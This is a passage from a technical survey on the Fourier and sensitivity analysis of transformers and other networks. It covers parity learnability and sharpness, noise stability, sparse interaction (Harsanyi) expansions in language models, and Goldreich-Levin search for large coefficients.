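$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B(x)^2] \ge \frac{I[f]}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

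where $I[f]$ is the average sensitivity, $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity, $I[f] = n$, so the right-hand side grows like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. If the weights stay fixed, the enlargement has to grow with the length of the input. For majority, whose average sensitivity is of order $\sqrt n$, the right-hand side goes to zero.

Their main theorem concerns sharpness, the expected squared change in the output after adding a random vector of length $r$ to the parameters (leaving out the vectors that encode positions). For a transformer with $L$ layers, token vectors of dimension $d > 12L$ and outputs −1 and +1,

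$$\lim_{r\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \text{sharpness} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{I[f]}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ grows at least in proportion to $d$. For real-valued outputs between −1 and 1, the first term on the right is halved.

For parity and large $d$, the bound is close to 1. The enlargement that parity requires depends on near-exact cancellations, which a random change to the parameters usually destroys. The average sensitivity of the perturbed network $g$ then grows much more slowly than $n$, so its Fourier weight at degree $n$, where parity has all its weight, goes to zero. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared difference between $g$ and parity is at least $(1-\hat g(\{1,\dots,n\}))^2$, which approaches 1, the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0.

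By the theorem, parity solutions can exist, but on long inputs almost all their neighbours in parameter space compute something else. This would explain why training rarely finds these solutions, and why a network that has learned parity on short strings fails on longer ones, since any small deviation from an exact solution matters once the input is long enough. The theorem also implies that random initialisation rarely produces a highly sensitive transformer. However, Hahn and Rofin prove results about the loss landscape, not about the path that gradient descent takes through it.

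For outputs of −1 and +1, $I[f]$ is the average degree of the Fourier weight, so the theorem's bound is informative only if a substantial share of the weight lies at degrees proportional to $n$. It doesn't distinguish degree 2 from degree 20. Even a function with all its weight at degree 100 would have $I[f]/n = 0.01$ on 10,000 tokens, and the theorem would allow it an almost flat neighbourhood.

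It also takes $n$ to infinity before $r$ goes to zero, and the inputs must be extremely long because the constant $C$ contains the factor $e^{4dM}$. Here $M$ is the sum, over all layers after the first, of the largest norm of the matrix that produces the scores. For two layers with $d = 64$ and $M = 1$, this factor is about $10^{111}$, so the first inequality gives no information about parity unless the input has more than $10^{220}$ bits.

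The evidence for an effect at realistic lengths is experimental. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers without causal masking, so that every position could attend to every other, on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness increased steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean of all bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. When they trained on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. These results cover only successful runs, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the others.

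The difficulty disappears if the transformer is allowed to write down intermediate results. It can output the running parity $t_i = x_i t_{i-1}$ after each bit, so each step multiplies only two values and has degree 2 and average sensitivity 2. Sharpness stayed low in this setting even for strings of around 300 bits. A transformer can thus compute a function of degree around 300 by computing one low-degree function per step.

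### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

More than a year before this theorem, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared the sensitivity of transformers with that of recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state, so it can compute parity by keeping track of a single bit.

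They divided the average sensitivity by $n$, which gives 1 for parity and about 1/2 for a random function. They tested untrained networks mostly on 20-bit strings, though lengths ranged from 5 to 200. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' values clustered near zero, while the LSTMs' were higher but still below 1/2. With the smaller initial weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

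They then trained both architectures to zero error on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with coin-toss labels. In a sample this small, almost certainly no two strings differ in just one bit, so the labels contain no direct information about sensitivity. The trained networks' sensitivity must therefore come from the architecture and the training procedure. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, and the transformers consistently ended up with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

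Low values on this scale need not mean low degree. At 40 bits, a value of 0.1 corresponds to an average degree of 4.

Transformers and LSTMs differed more sharply on sparse functions. When trained on 30,000 examples of the parity of 4 bits out of 40, transformers predicted new examples almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted every training example but had an accuracy near 50% on new ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised and transformers did not. Transformers learned the sparse parity even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. A training set of 2,500 examples could be enough, but 1,000 were too few. Transformers did not generalise well on the parity of 5 bits out of 100.

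Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain this success. All 91,390 parities of 4 bits out of 40 have the same average sensitivity, so a preference for low sensitivity can't help a network choose among them. Two of their other results go against the general pattern. Transformers had no advantage on variable-length versions of these tasks, and they did not consistently end up less sensitive than LSTMs on two datasets of film reviews.

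Hahn and Rofin later connected such results to the sharpness of the loss landscape. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs of random 10-bit functions. Across all 1,024 inputs, the trained transformers computed functions with lower average sensitivity than the originals. They then trained new transformers on the complete table of either the original function or the learned one. The transformers that fitted the less sensitive, learned function ended in flatter regions.

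### When noisy inputs favour a simpler function

Low-sensitivity bias can also lead a transformer to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) train transformers on noisy inputs with correct labels. They compute the label $f(x)$ from a random input $x$, flip each bit of $x$ with probability $p$, and show the network only the noisy copy $z$ with that label. They then test whether the network computes $f$ on clean inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues had studied the easier reverse case, in which a transformer trains on clean inputs and receives noisy ones only later.

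The average label for a given noisy input is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z] = \sum_S (1-2p)^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(z),$$

so noise shrinks the high-degree terms most. The best yes-or-no prediction from $z$ is the sign of this sum, which Peters and colleagues call $f_N^*$. If $f_N^*$ equals $f$, a network can find $f$ by minimising its training error. This holds for any parity, because noise only rescales its single term, and for majority on an odd number of bits.

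Transformers did well on these functions. With 2,000 noisy examples of a majority of 3 or 5 relevant bits among 20 to 50, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise rates and came close to the optimum. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, some transformers succeeded despite the noise, and almost no LSTMs did. Even the true parity predicts only 70% of the labels from the noisy inputs at a noise rate of $p = 0.1$.

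For most functions, noise can make the best predictor $f_N^*$ differ from $f$. For example, let $f$ be the AND of two bits, which is true only if both bits are. When both noisy bits are true, the original bits were both true with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is below 1/2 once $p$ exceeds about 29%. Above that threshold, the best prediction is always "false", so $f_N^*$ has average sensitivity 0, while $f$ has average sensitivity 1.

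For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of $f_N^*$ is about

$$\frac n\pi \arccos\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 1-2p .$$

This is $0.43n$ at 10% noise and $0.24n$ at 30%, compared with $0.5n$ for $f$. The result holds only on average, and they give a threshold function of six bits for which $f_N^*$ is more sensitive than $f$.

They tested transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a subset of ten bits, at noise rates up to 30%. The transformers recovered $f$ only when $f$ and $f_N^*$ were about equally sensitive and about equally accurate on noisy inputs. In other cases, they predicted noisy data almost optimally but failed on clean inputs. This doesn't yet show a bias towards low sensitivity, since any method that minimises error on noisy data should learn $f_N^*$ rather than $f$ when $f_N^*$ is clearly more accurate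 on that data.

To separate the two causes, they looked for a function $f$ that is almost as accurate as $f_N^*$. They chose one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of its eight relevant bits are 1. At 20% noise, $f_N^*$ also outputs 1 when exactly two of them are. The calculated accuracy on noisy inputs is 62.4% for $f_N^*$ and 62.0% for $f$, and their average sensitivities are about 2.6 and 3.5. A training set of 10,000 examples barely distinguishes the two functions, yet transformers moved towards $f_N^*$. LSTMs found neither function and overfitted the training data.

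Adding a term $-\lambda I$ to the loss, where $I$ estimates the network's average sensitivity, allowed transformers to learn $f$, but only for a narrow range of $\lambda$. (The abstract calls this term a penalty on high sensitivity, but the minus sign makes it a reward.) The same term did not help with a four-bit majority, with ties counted as 1, at 32% noise. In that case $f_N^*$ outputs 0 only when all four bits are 0, and its advantage on noisy inputs is about 2 percentage points instead of 0.4.

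The experiment with the eight-bit function is good evidence that the bias can determine which of two nearly equivalent solutions a transformer learns. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because $f$ and $f_N^*$ were usually identical below about 10% noise for the random functions tested, and independent bit flips are a crude model of errors in text.

### Noise stability as a replacement for average sensitivity

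In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure for language models. Their theoretical objection is that flipping a bit has no natural counterpart for real-valued inputs, such as the vectors that represent tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues had proposed a way of extending the measure to real-valued inputs, but Haris and colleagues consider such extensions cumbersome.

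Their empirical objection is that only a few tokens matter much. They measured each token's influence in GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa as the average size of the output's derivative with respect to that token's vector. In 256-token inputs, only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and the first and last tokens had the most.

They compare this with Friedgut's theorem, which states that a function with outputs −1 and +1 and average sensitivity $I$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with a function that depends on at most $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ input variables. They derive a limit of 1,024 influential tokens from the theorem and conclude that average sensitivity describes these models poorly. The comparison is weak because, in any model, at most ten tokens can each hold a tenth of the total influence. The measurement does show that influence is concentrated,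 since those 5 to 10 tokens together hold at least half of it.

Their replacement is noise stability with Gaussian noise. Let $X$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussians and let $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is an independent copy. The noise stability of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)] = \sum_{k} \rho^k\, W_k ,$$

where $W_k$ is the weight at degree $k$ in an expansion that uses Hermite polynomials in place of parities. The formula is the same as for Boolean inputs, but degree has a slightly different meaning. A Hermite polynomial of degree 5 can involve a single input raised to the fifth power, so high degree no longer implies an interaction among many inputs.

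If the noise stability is at least $1-\delta$ times the total weight, the share of the weight at degree $T$ or more is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^T} .$$

(The lemma in the main text has a sign error in the corresponding formula for $T$, but the appendix version is correct.) For example, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, less than 10% of the weight is at degree 7 or more. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the bound becomes $I[f]/T$ divided by the total weight, which is the bound from average sensitivity, so noise stability with a well-chosen $\rho$ never gives a worse bound than average sensitivity.

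Haris and colleagues compare the two bounds for four language models at degree 15 and 256 tokens:

| Bound from | RoBERTa | Gemma | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Noise stability | 0.02 | 0.0157 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

These figures are upper bounds on the high-degree weight, which nobody measured directly. The low-degree weight also includes the constant term. If the GPT-2 figure in the first row is $I[f]/15$ as a share of the total weight, then $I[f]$ is 0.045 of the total. The variance cannot exceed $I[f]$, so over 95% of the weight would be on the constant term, and the bound would be low mostly because the output hardly varies.

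### How attention layers affect noise stability

Two of their theorems describe a single attention layer with Gaussian inputs as the dimension $d$ of the token vectors goes to infinity. In the first, the attention score of two tokens is the inner product of their vectors. A token's score with itself is about $d$, while its scores with other tokens are of order $\sqrt d$, so in the limit each token attends only to itself. This makes the layer linear, and its noise stability is proportional to $\rho$.

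In the second case, a random matrix produces the scores, and each token copies the token with the highest score. Noise can change which token that is, so the noise stability is proportional to $\rho\, s(\rho)$, where $s(\rho)$ is the probability that the choice stays the same. With two tokens, $s(\rho) = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho^2)/\pi$, so at $\rho = 0.9$ the stability is 0.72, compared with 0.9 if the choice never changed. Choosing a token therefore adds weight above degree 1. The layer doesn't average over many positions in either case, which shows how much the argument for small one-token effects depends on bounded scores.

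For deep ReLU networks, they repeatedly apply the formula for one ReLU and find that noise stability settles near $2/(3\pi)$, about 0.21. This calculation ignores that a ReLU halves the mean square of its input. Rescaling after every layer, as in the conjugate kernel calculations above, makes the correlation between the two outputs rise with depth instead of falling. The recurrence also fails for some of their transformers, whose measured stability drops to zero.

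### Training for noise stability

Haris and colleagues also reward noise stability during training. For each training input $X$, they make a copy $Y$ by keeping each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and replacing it with a random token otherwise. They then subtract a multiple of $\sum_i M(X)_i M(Y)_i$ from the loss, where $M(X)_i$ is the probability the model assigns to class $i$ on input $X$. This takes one extra forward pass per step.

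On addition modulo 113, the model generalised after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500, a 27% reduction. They report a similar speed-up for parities of two or three bits with noisy labels. A small four-layer language model, trained on 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens, reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000.

The parity result is surprising because the target function is unstable. A parity of $k$ bits has noise stability of only $\rho^k$. Without the extra term, a transformer's stability starts high and falls towards this value, and the fall begins before the validation loss drops. The extra term rewards stability and so opposes this fall, yet it speeds up training. Haris and colleagues call the effect unexpected and leave its explanation to future work.

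### Low sensitivity without a short expansion

Average sensitivity and noise stability depend only on the total weight at each degree, so neither measures how many terms share that weight. The functions $x_1$ and $(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$ have the same average sensitivity and the same noise stability at every $\rho$, but the first has one term and the second has $n$. Noise stability therefore can't detect the dependence on a few tokens that led Haris and colleagues to propose it. With 256 tokens, the equally weighted sum of all pairwise products, scaled to variance 1, has an average sensitivity of only 2, but it has 32,640 terms, and reproducing 90% of its variance takes 29,376 of them.

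A transformer's real-valued output can have low average sensitivity simply because it varies little. For example, parity multiplied by $1/n$ changes by only $2/n$ when one bit flips, so it satisfies the $1/n$ limit on one-token effects even though all its Fourier weight is at degree $n$. One therefore has to divide the average sensitivity by the variance to learn about degree. The ratio is the average degree of the non-constant terms.

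For a classifier's yes-or-no output, Friedgut's theorem limits the number of relevant inputs, and therefore the number of terms, independently of $n$. But the limit is too large to be useful. With an average sensitivity of 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about a million inputs even if the unknown constant in the exponent is only 1.

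## Sparse interactions when parts of an input are masked

So far, a short expansion has meant one with few parity terms. Papers on explaining individual predictions often expand the masking function of one input into ANDs instead, each active only when every part of the input in some set is kept. The main theorem about this expansion, also called the Möbius expansion, gives conditions under which few of its terms are large.

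Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it receives only the inputs in $S$ and the rest are masked. The interaction of $S$ is the alternating sum

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend. As an invented example, take the review "It never fails" and mask only the last two words. Suppose the model's logit for "positive review" is 0.2 with both words masked, −0.4 with only "never" kept, −2.0 with only "fails" kept, and 1.5 with both kept. The interaction of the empty set is then 0.2. "Never" alone has the interaction −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, and "fails" alone has −2.0 − 0.2 = −2.2. The interaction of the pair is 1.5 + 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 4.1.

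Adding up the interactions of all the subsets that are kept gives back the output:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) .$$

With both words kept, this is 0.2 − 0.6 − 2.2 + 4.1 = 1.5. Substituting the definition of $I(T)$ shows why it works in general. The output $v(L)$ for each smaller set $L$ appears once for every $T$ between $L$ and $S$, with plus and minus signs that cancel, so only $v(S)$ remains. The identity holds for any function, including a table of random numbers, so an exact match is no evidence about how a network works. The substantive claim is that most of the $2^n$ interactions are close to zero.

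### Three conditions for sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derive this claim from three conditions. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the correct answer, and let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all sets $S$ of $m$ inputs. The conditions are:

- Low order: $I(S) = 0$ for every set of more than $M$ inputs.
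- Monotonicity: $\bar u(m') \le \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$, so confidence rises on average as less is masked.
- Slow decay: $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$, for some constant $p > 0$.

If $p = 1$, a model that sees half of the inputs gains, on average, at least half of the confidence it gains from all of them. The phrase "Never fails" violates monotonicity, because $\bar u$ falls from 0 to −1.4 and then rises to 1.3.

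The proof first bounds the sum $A_k$ of all interactions among exactly $k$ inputs. A given set of $k$ inputs lies inside a random set of $m$ inputs with probability $\binom mk / \binom nk$, so

$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom mk}{\binom nk}\, A_k .$$

Monotonicity and slow decay imply that $0 \le \bar u(m) \le m^p\, \bar u(1)$. The equations for $m = n, n-1, \dots, n-M$ determine the $A_k$ uniquely, so bounds on the averages also bound the $A_k$. Ren and colleagues conclude that $|A_k|$ is of order $n^{p+\delta}\,\bar u(1)$, where the correction $\delta$ itself depends on the $A_k$. When $M$ is fixed and $n$ is large, $\bar u(m)$ is nearly a polynomial in $m/n$ with coefficients $A_k$. A polynomial of fixed degree that stays within given bounds has bounded coefficients, so the correction amounts to a constant factor, which can grow exponentially with $M$.

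The last step goes from the sum to a count. Let $\eta_k$ be the share of the interactions that survives cancellation, meaning $A_k$ divided by the sum of the absolute values $|I(S)|$. Each interaction of size at least $\tau$ adds at least $\tau$ to that sum, so the number $R_k$ of such interactions among $k$ inputs satisfies

$$R_k \le \frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,|\eta_k|} = O\!\left(\frac{n^{p+\delta}\,\bar u(1)}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}\right).$$

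### What the conditions leave open

An AND of $d$ inputs and a parity of $d$ inputs are both polynomials of degree $d$ in those inputs, so the low-order condition is equivalent to the masking function having Fourier degree at most $M$. The theorem assumes this low degree and therefore cannot explain it. Low order alone already limits the number of terms to order $n^M$, and the theorem improves the exponent.

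Ren and colleagues justify the condition informally, arguing that an AND among 100 inputs, which disappears as soon as one of them is masked, is a sign of overfitting. They also show that the condition holds if all derivatives of the output above order $M$ are zero. That would make the network a polynomial. ReLU networks are not polynomials, so for them the condition has to be checked on the interactions themselves.

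The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but far from necessary, because requiring slow decay rules out some of the sparsest functions. For example, if the output is a single AND of two words, keeping only one word has no effect, so $\bar u(1) = 0$ and no value of $p$ satisfies the slow-decay condition.

The three conditions are also not quite sufficient, because monotonicity and slow decay restrict only averages. For example, suppose a model with 100 inputs adds 1 to its output for each input kept, so that $\bar u(m) = m$. Suppose it also has an interaction of +10 on half of the 161,700 triples of inputs and −10 on the other half. These interactions cancel in every average, so all three conditions still hold, with $M = 3$ and $p = 1$, but the expansion has 161,700 large interactions. The bound holds for this example only because $\eta_3 = 0$ makes it infinite.

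Ren and colleagues argue that the interactions remain sparse under near-cancellation unless $\eta_k$ is exponentially small. For a fixed order, much milder cancellation makes the bound useless. With 100 inputs, $p = 1.5$, $\bar u(1) = \tau$ and no correction $\delta$, the bound on triples exceeds the total number of triples once $\eta_3$ is below 0.6%. Interactions of equal size with random signs would have an $\eta_3$ of about 0.2%. The result therefore has, in effect, a fourth condition, which is a lower limit on $\eta_k$.

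Whether the conditions hold also depends on what replaces the masked inputs. In the earlier example of three-bit majority at (+1, +1, +1), setting masked bits to −1 makes the averages $\bar u(0), \dots, \bar u(3)$ equal to 0, 0, 2 and 2, so slow decay fails for every $p$. If the masked bits are instead set to random values, the averages are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, and all the conditions hold with $p = 1$ and $M = 3$.

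Papers differ in how they replace the masked parts. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces masked image patches with the average colour of all images, and masked words in language models with a special mask token. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces a word's embedding with a vector meant to carry no information. Training a model to predict the next word in ordinary text rarely exposes it to either of these word replacements.

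### Evidence from language models

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset, each ending just before the word to be predicted. They masked only ten meaningful words per passage, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. An interaction counted as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
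|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that satisfy monotonicity | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Salient interactions in those passages | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other passages | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Theoretical bound, average over passages | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The estimated $p$ was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. These results support monotonicity and slow decay, but only on a favourable selection of passages. Ren and colleagues discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", and passages where revealing all ten words raised the log-odds by less than a threshold of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The second filter removed many of the cases most likely to violate monotonicity.

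Passages that violate monotonicity also had fairly sparse interactions, though 1.5 to 2.2 times as many as passages that satisfy it. The conditions therefore explain at most part of the sparsity. The low-order condition hardly matters in this experiment, because Ren and colleagues set $M = 9$, which excludes only one of the 1,024 interactions.

The comparison with the theoretical bound is weaker evidence than it seems. By the definition of $\eta_k$, the ratio $|A_k|/|\eta_k|$ is the sum of the absolute interactions. Evaluated with a passage's own values of $\delta$ and $\eta_k$, the bound equals this sum divided by $\tau$, which is always at least the number of absolute interactions above $\tau$, whatever their values. To test the theorem, one would have to limit $p$, $\delta$ and $\eta_k$ in advance.

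Ren and colleagues concede that the theory does not require $p$ to be small. They say they aimed to identify conditions under which sparsity emerges, not to guarantee it for every network. They also trained a small network on the parity of ten bits and found values of $p$ between 9.9 and 19.7, so the condition distinguishes this task from ordinary language prediction.

Later papers from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University quote the theorem in a simpler form. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of salient interactions as order $n^{\xi}/\tau$, with $\xi$ between 1.9 and 2.2. Cheng and colleagues give $n^p$, with $p$ between 1.5 and 2. Neither formula contains $\eta_k$, and without it the example with 161,700 triples is a counterexample.

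The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues applies the theory to Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models during fine-tuning. It restates the three conditions but does not test them. It plots the interactions from 20 inputs per combination of model and dataset, and most of them are close to zero. It also measures how much of the total effect remains after positive and negative effects cancel. Almost nothing remained among the interactions that fine-tuning removed, most of which involved many words. The measure pools all orders, so it differs from $\eta_k$, but the result suggests that heavy cancellation occurs in language models.

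### Why the AND expansion amplifies noise

Suppose each output $v(T)$ contains an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The interaction of $d$ inputs adds and subtracts $2^d$ outputs, so its error has variance $2^d\sigma^2$. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all $2^n$ outputs, so its error has variance $\sigma^2/2^n$. With ten inputs and $\sigma = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the error is 0.32 for the interaction of all ten inputs and 0.0003 for each Fourier coefficient.

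The difference arises because ANDs are not orthogonal. Two ANDs are both active whenever all the inputs in both sets are kept, so the average of their product is never zero. Finding the interaction of a large set requires subtracting the effects of all its subsets, and the errors accumulate. For the same reason, there is no counterpart to Parseval's identity. Deleting many small interactions of the same sign can cause a large error on the unmasked input, where every AND is active, and the theorem does not bound this error.

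Ren and colleagues acknowledge that noise destroys sparsity, and they removed the noise before counting. They allowed each output to shift by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the fully visible and the fully masked input, and chose the shifts that minimised the sum of the absolute interactions. This is a reasonable way to look for a sparse approximation, but an interaction of five words combines 32 outputs, so the shifts can change it by up to 1.28 times that difference. The counts in the table therefore describe a function close to the network's, and the network's own interactions may be much less sparse.

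Amplification may also explain an apparent conflict with the earlier results on random initialisation. The 2024 paper on training dynamics found that medium-order interactions dominate before training, whereas shallow random ReLU networks have most of their Fourier weight at low degree. A parity of six inputs with a coefficient of only 0.01 contributes 0.64 to the interaction of those inputs. Pure noise would produce a similar pattern, since with ten inputs its expected total effect at order $k$ is proportional to $\binom{10}{k}2^{k/2}$, which peaks at $k = 6$.

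### Sparsity depends on the basis

Let $b_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is kept and 0 if it is masked, so that $b_i = (1+z_i)/2$ in terms of the earlier ±1 variables. An AND of $d$ inputs is the product of their $b_i$ and, like a leaf of a decision tree, multiplies out to $2^d$ parity terms, here with equal coefficients. In the other direction, each $z_i$ equals $2b_i - 1$, so a parity of $d$ inputs is

$$\chi_S(z) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{d-|T|}\, 2^{|T|} \prod_{i\in T} b_i .$$

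This has $2^d$ AND terms, with coefficients as large as $2^d$. Changing the basis never changes a function's degree, but it can change the number of terms exponentially:

| Masking function | Parity terms | AND terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND of d inputs | 2^d | 1 |
| OR of d inputs | 2^d | 2^d − 1 |
| Parity of d inputs | 1 | 2^d |
| Majority at (+1, +1, +1), masked bits set to −1 | 4 | 5 |
| The same, masked bits random and averaged | 8 | 4 |

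Ren and colleagues set parity aside as an atypical task that involves no inference patterns, but in the Fourier basis parity is a single pattern. Sparsity in the AND basis shows that a few ANDs describe the function well, which is a weaker claim than saying the network reasons with a few symbolic rules.

A term's importance also depends on the basis. An AND of ten words with an effect of 1 is active on only one in 1,024 uniformly random masks, so deleting it from an approximation raises the mean squared error over those masks by about 0.001. But the deletion changes the prediction for the complete sentence by 1.

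ORs are a practical problem for the AND basis, because a model may recognise the sky from any one of many blue patches. The group's later papers therefore split the output into two functions, expand one into ANDs and the other into ORs, and choose the split that minimises the sum of the interactions' absolute values. This gives about twice as many terms as outputs to match, so the same function has many exact expansions.

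*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a function of five inputs that takes four terms with ANDs and ORs but six with ANDs alone. Chen and colleagues also ran the minimisation twice on the same BERT model and film review, starting from different splits. Only 21% of the 100 most salient interactions were the same in both runs. They conclude that sparsity and exact matching do not guarantee that an interaction faithfully describes the network, and they propose keeping the interactions that several networks share. This makes the selection more stable but can discard patterns that only one network uses.

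All these experiments use about ten inputs because an exact expansion requires the output for every mask. SPEX, an algorithm that searches for large parity coefficients, requires the outputs for far fewer masks.

### From a short AND expansion to a small network

A sum of $s$ AND terms is also a small neural network. For inputs of 0 and 1,

$$\prod_{i\in S} b_i = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} b_i - (|S|-1)\Big),$$

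because the expression in brackets is 1 if all the inputs in $S$ are 1, and zero or negative otherwise. One hidden layer with one ReLU per term therefore computes the whole sum exactly, with the interactions as output weights. An expansion with 50 interactions needs 50 ReLUs, plus a bias for the constant, whatever the number of inputs or the order of the terms.

*Sketching and Neural Networks* (Daniely, Lazic and colleagues, 2016) uses this identity to compute such sums from compressed inputs. The original inputs are long binary vectors with at most $k$ ones. The method assigns each position at random to one of about $2.7k$ buckets and sets a bucket to 1 if any position in it is 1. It repeats this $t$ times and reads a position as 1 only if its buckets in all $t$ rounds are 1, which is wrong with probability at most $e^{-t}$. Reading a position is an AND of buckets, so an AND of several positions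 is a larger AND of buckets and still takes one ReLU. The resulting network has $s$ hidden units and is correct with high probability for any given input. The same construction is exact on the uncompressed input.

Similarly, in the Fourier basis, $k$ parity terms of degree at most $d$ need at most $kd$ ReLUs in one hidden layer, because the earlier construction computes a parity of $d$ inputs with $d$ ReLUs. The converse of each result is false, because $n$ ReLUs can compute the parity of $n$ inputs, which has $2^n$ AND terms, and a single ReLU can compute their AND, which has $2^n$ parity terms.

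## Algorithms that find the large coefficients

The full Walsh-Hadamard transform gives every coefficient, but it needs the network's output at all $2^n$ inputs. Computing those outputs usually takes longer than the transform itself. Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, transformed a table of $2^{28}$ values, about 268 million, in 185 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. Filling that table from a network that processes 1,000 inputs per second would take about three days, and each additional input variable would double the time.

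If only terms up to degree $d$ matter, one can query the network on random inputs and fit all those terms by regression. The number of terms grows like $n^d$. For $n = 100$, there are 166,751 terms up to degree 3 and 79 million up to degree 5. With 20,000 queries and a column for each term, the degree-5 regression needs a table with 1.6 trillion entries. A penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients (the LASSO) keeps the number of queries manageable, but the table still needs a column for every term. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, still recommend this regression when $n$ and $d$ are small, and found it usually more accurate than the same regression on ANDs. Larger problems require a way to find the large coefficients without listing every candidate.

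### Splitting the candidates into groups

Goldreich and Levin published the classic search algorithm in 1989 for a problem in cryptography. It finds every parity that agrees with a yes-or-no function on noticeably more than half of the inputs. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that a parity that agrees with the function on a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon$ of the inputs has a coefficient of $2\varepsilon$. This let Kushilevitz and Mansour use the algorithm to learn functions with a few large coefficients, such as small decision trees.

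Estimating a single coefficient is easy. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states that, for a function with values between −1 and 1, it takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ random queries to estimate a coefficient to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 4,200 queries are enough. But there are $2^n$ coefficients to check, so the algorithm checks whole groups of them at once.

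It goes through the inputs in order. After $\ell$ inputs, each group contains all the sets that have the same members among the first $\ell$ inputs. Call these shared members $U$. Write an input as $(y,z)$, where $y$ is the first $\ell$ bits and $z$ the rest. For a fixed $z$, averaging over $y$ removes every term outside the group:

$$\mathbb{E}_y[f(y,z)\,\chi_U(y)] = \sum_T \hat f(U\cup T)\,\chi_T(z),$$

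where $T$ runs over all subsets of the remaining inputs. By Parseval's identity, the mean square of this expression over $z$ is the group's Fourier weight. Writing the square as a product of two independent averages gives

$$W(U) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y,z)\,f(y',z)\,\chi_U(y)\,\chi_U(y')\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent but share the same $z$. Each sample takes two queries, no matter how many sets the group contains.

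Suppose we want all coefficients of absolute value at least $\gamma$. We start with all the sets in one group. At each step, we split every remaining group according to whether its sets contain the next input, estimate the weight of each half to within $\gamma^2/4$, and drop any half whose estimate is below $\gamma^2/2$. A coefficient of size at least $\gamma$ gives its group a weight of at least $\gamma^2$, so we never drop that group. Every group we keep has a true weight of at least $\gamma^2/4$. The groups don't overlap and the total weight is at most 1, so we keep at most $4/\gamma^2$ of them. After $n$ steps, each group is a single set whose coefficient has absolute value at least $\gamma/2$. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states the guarantee in this form.

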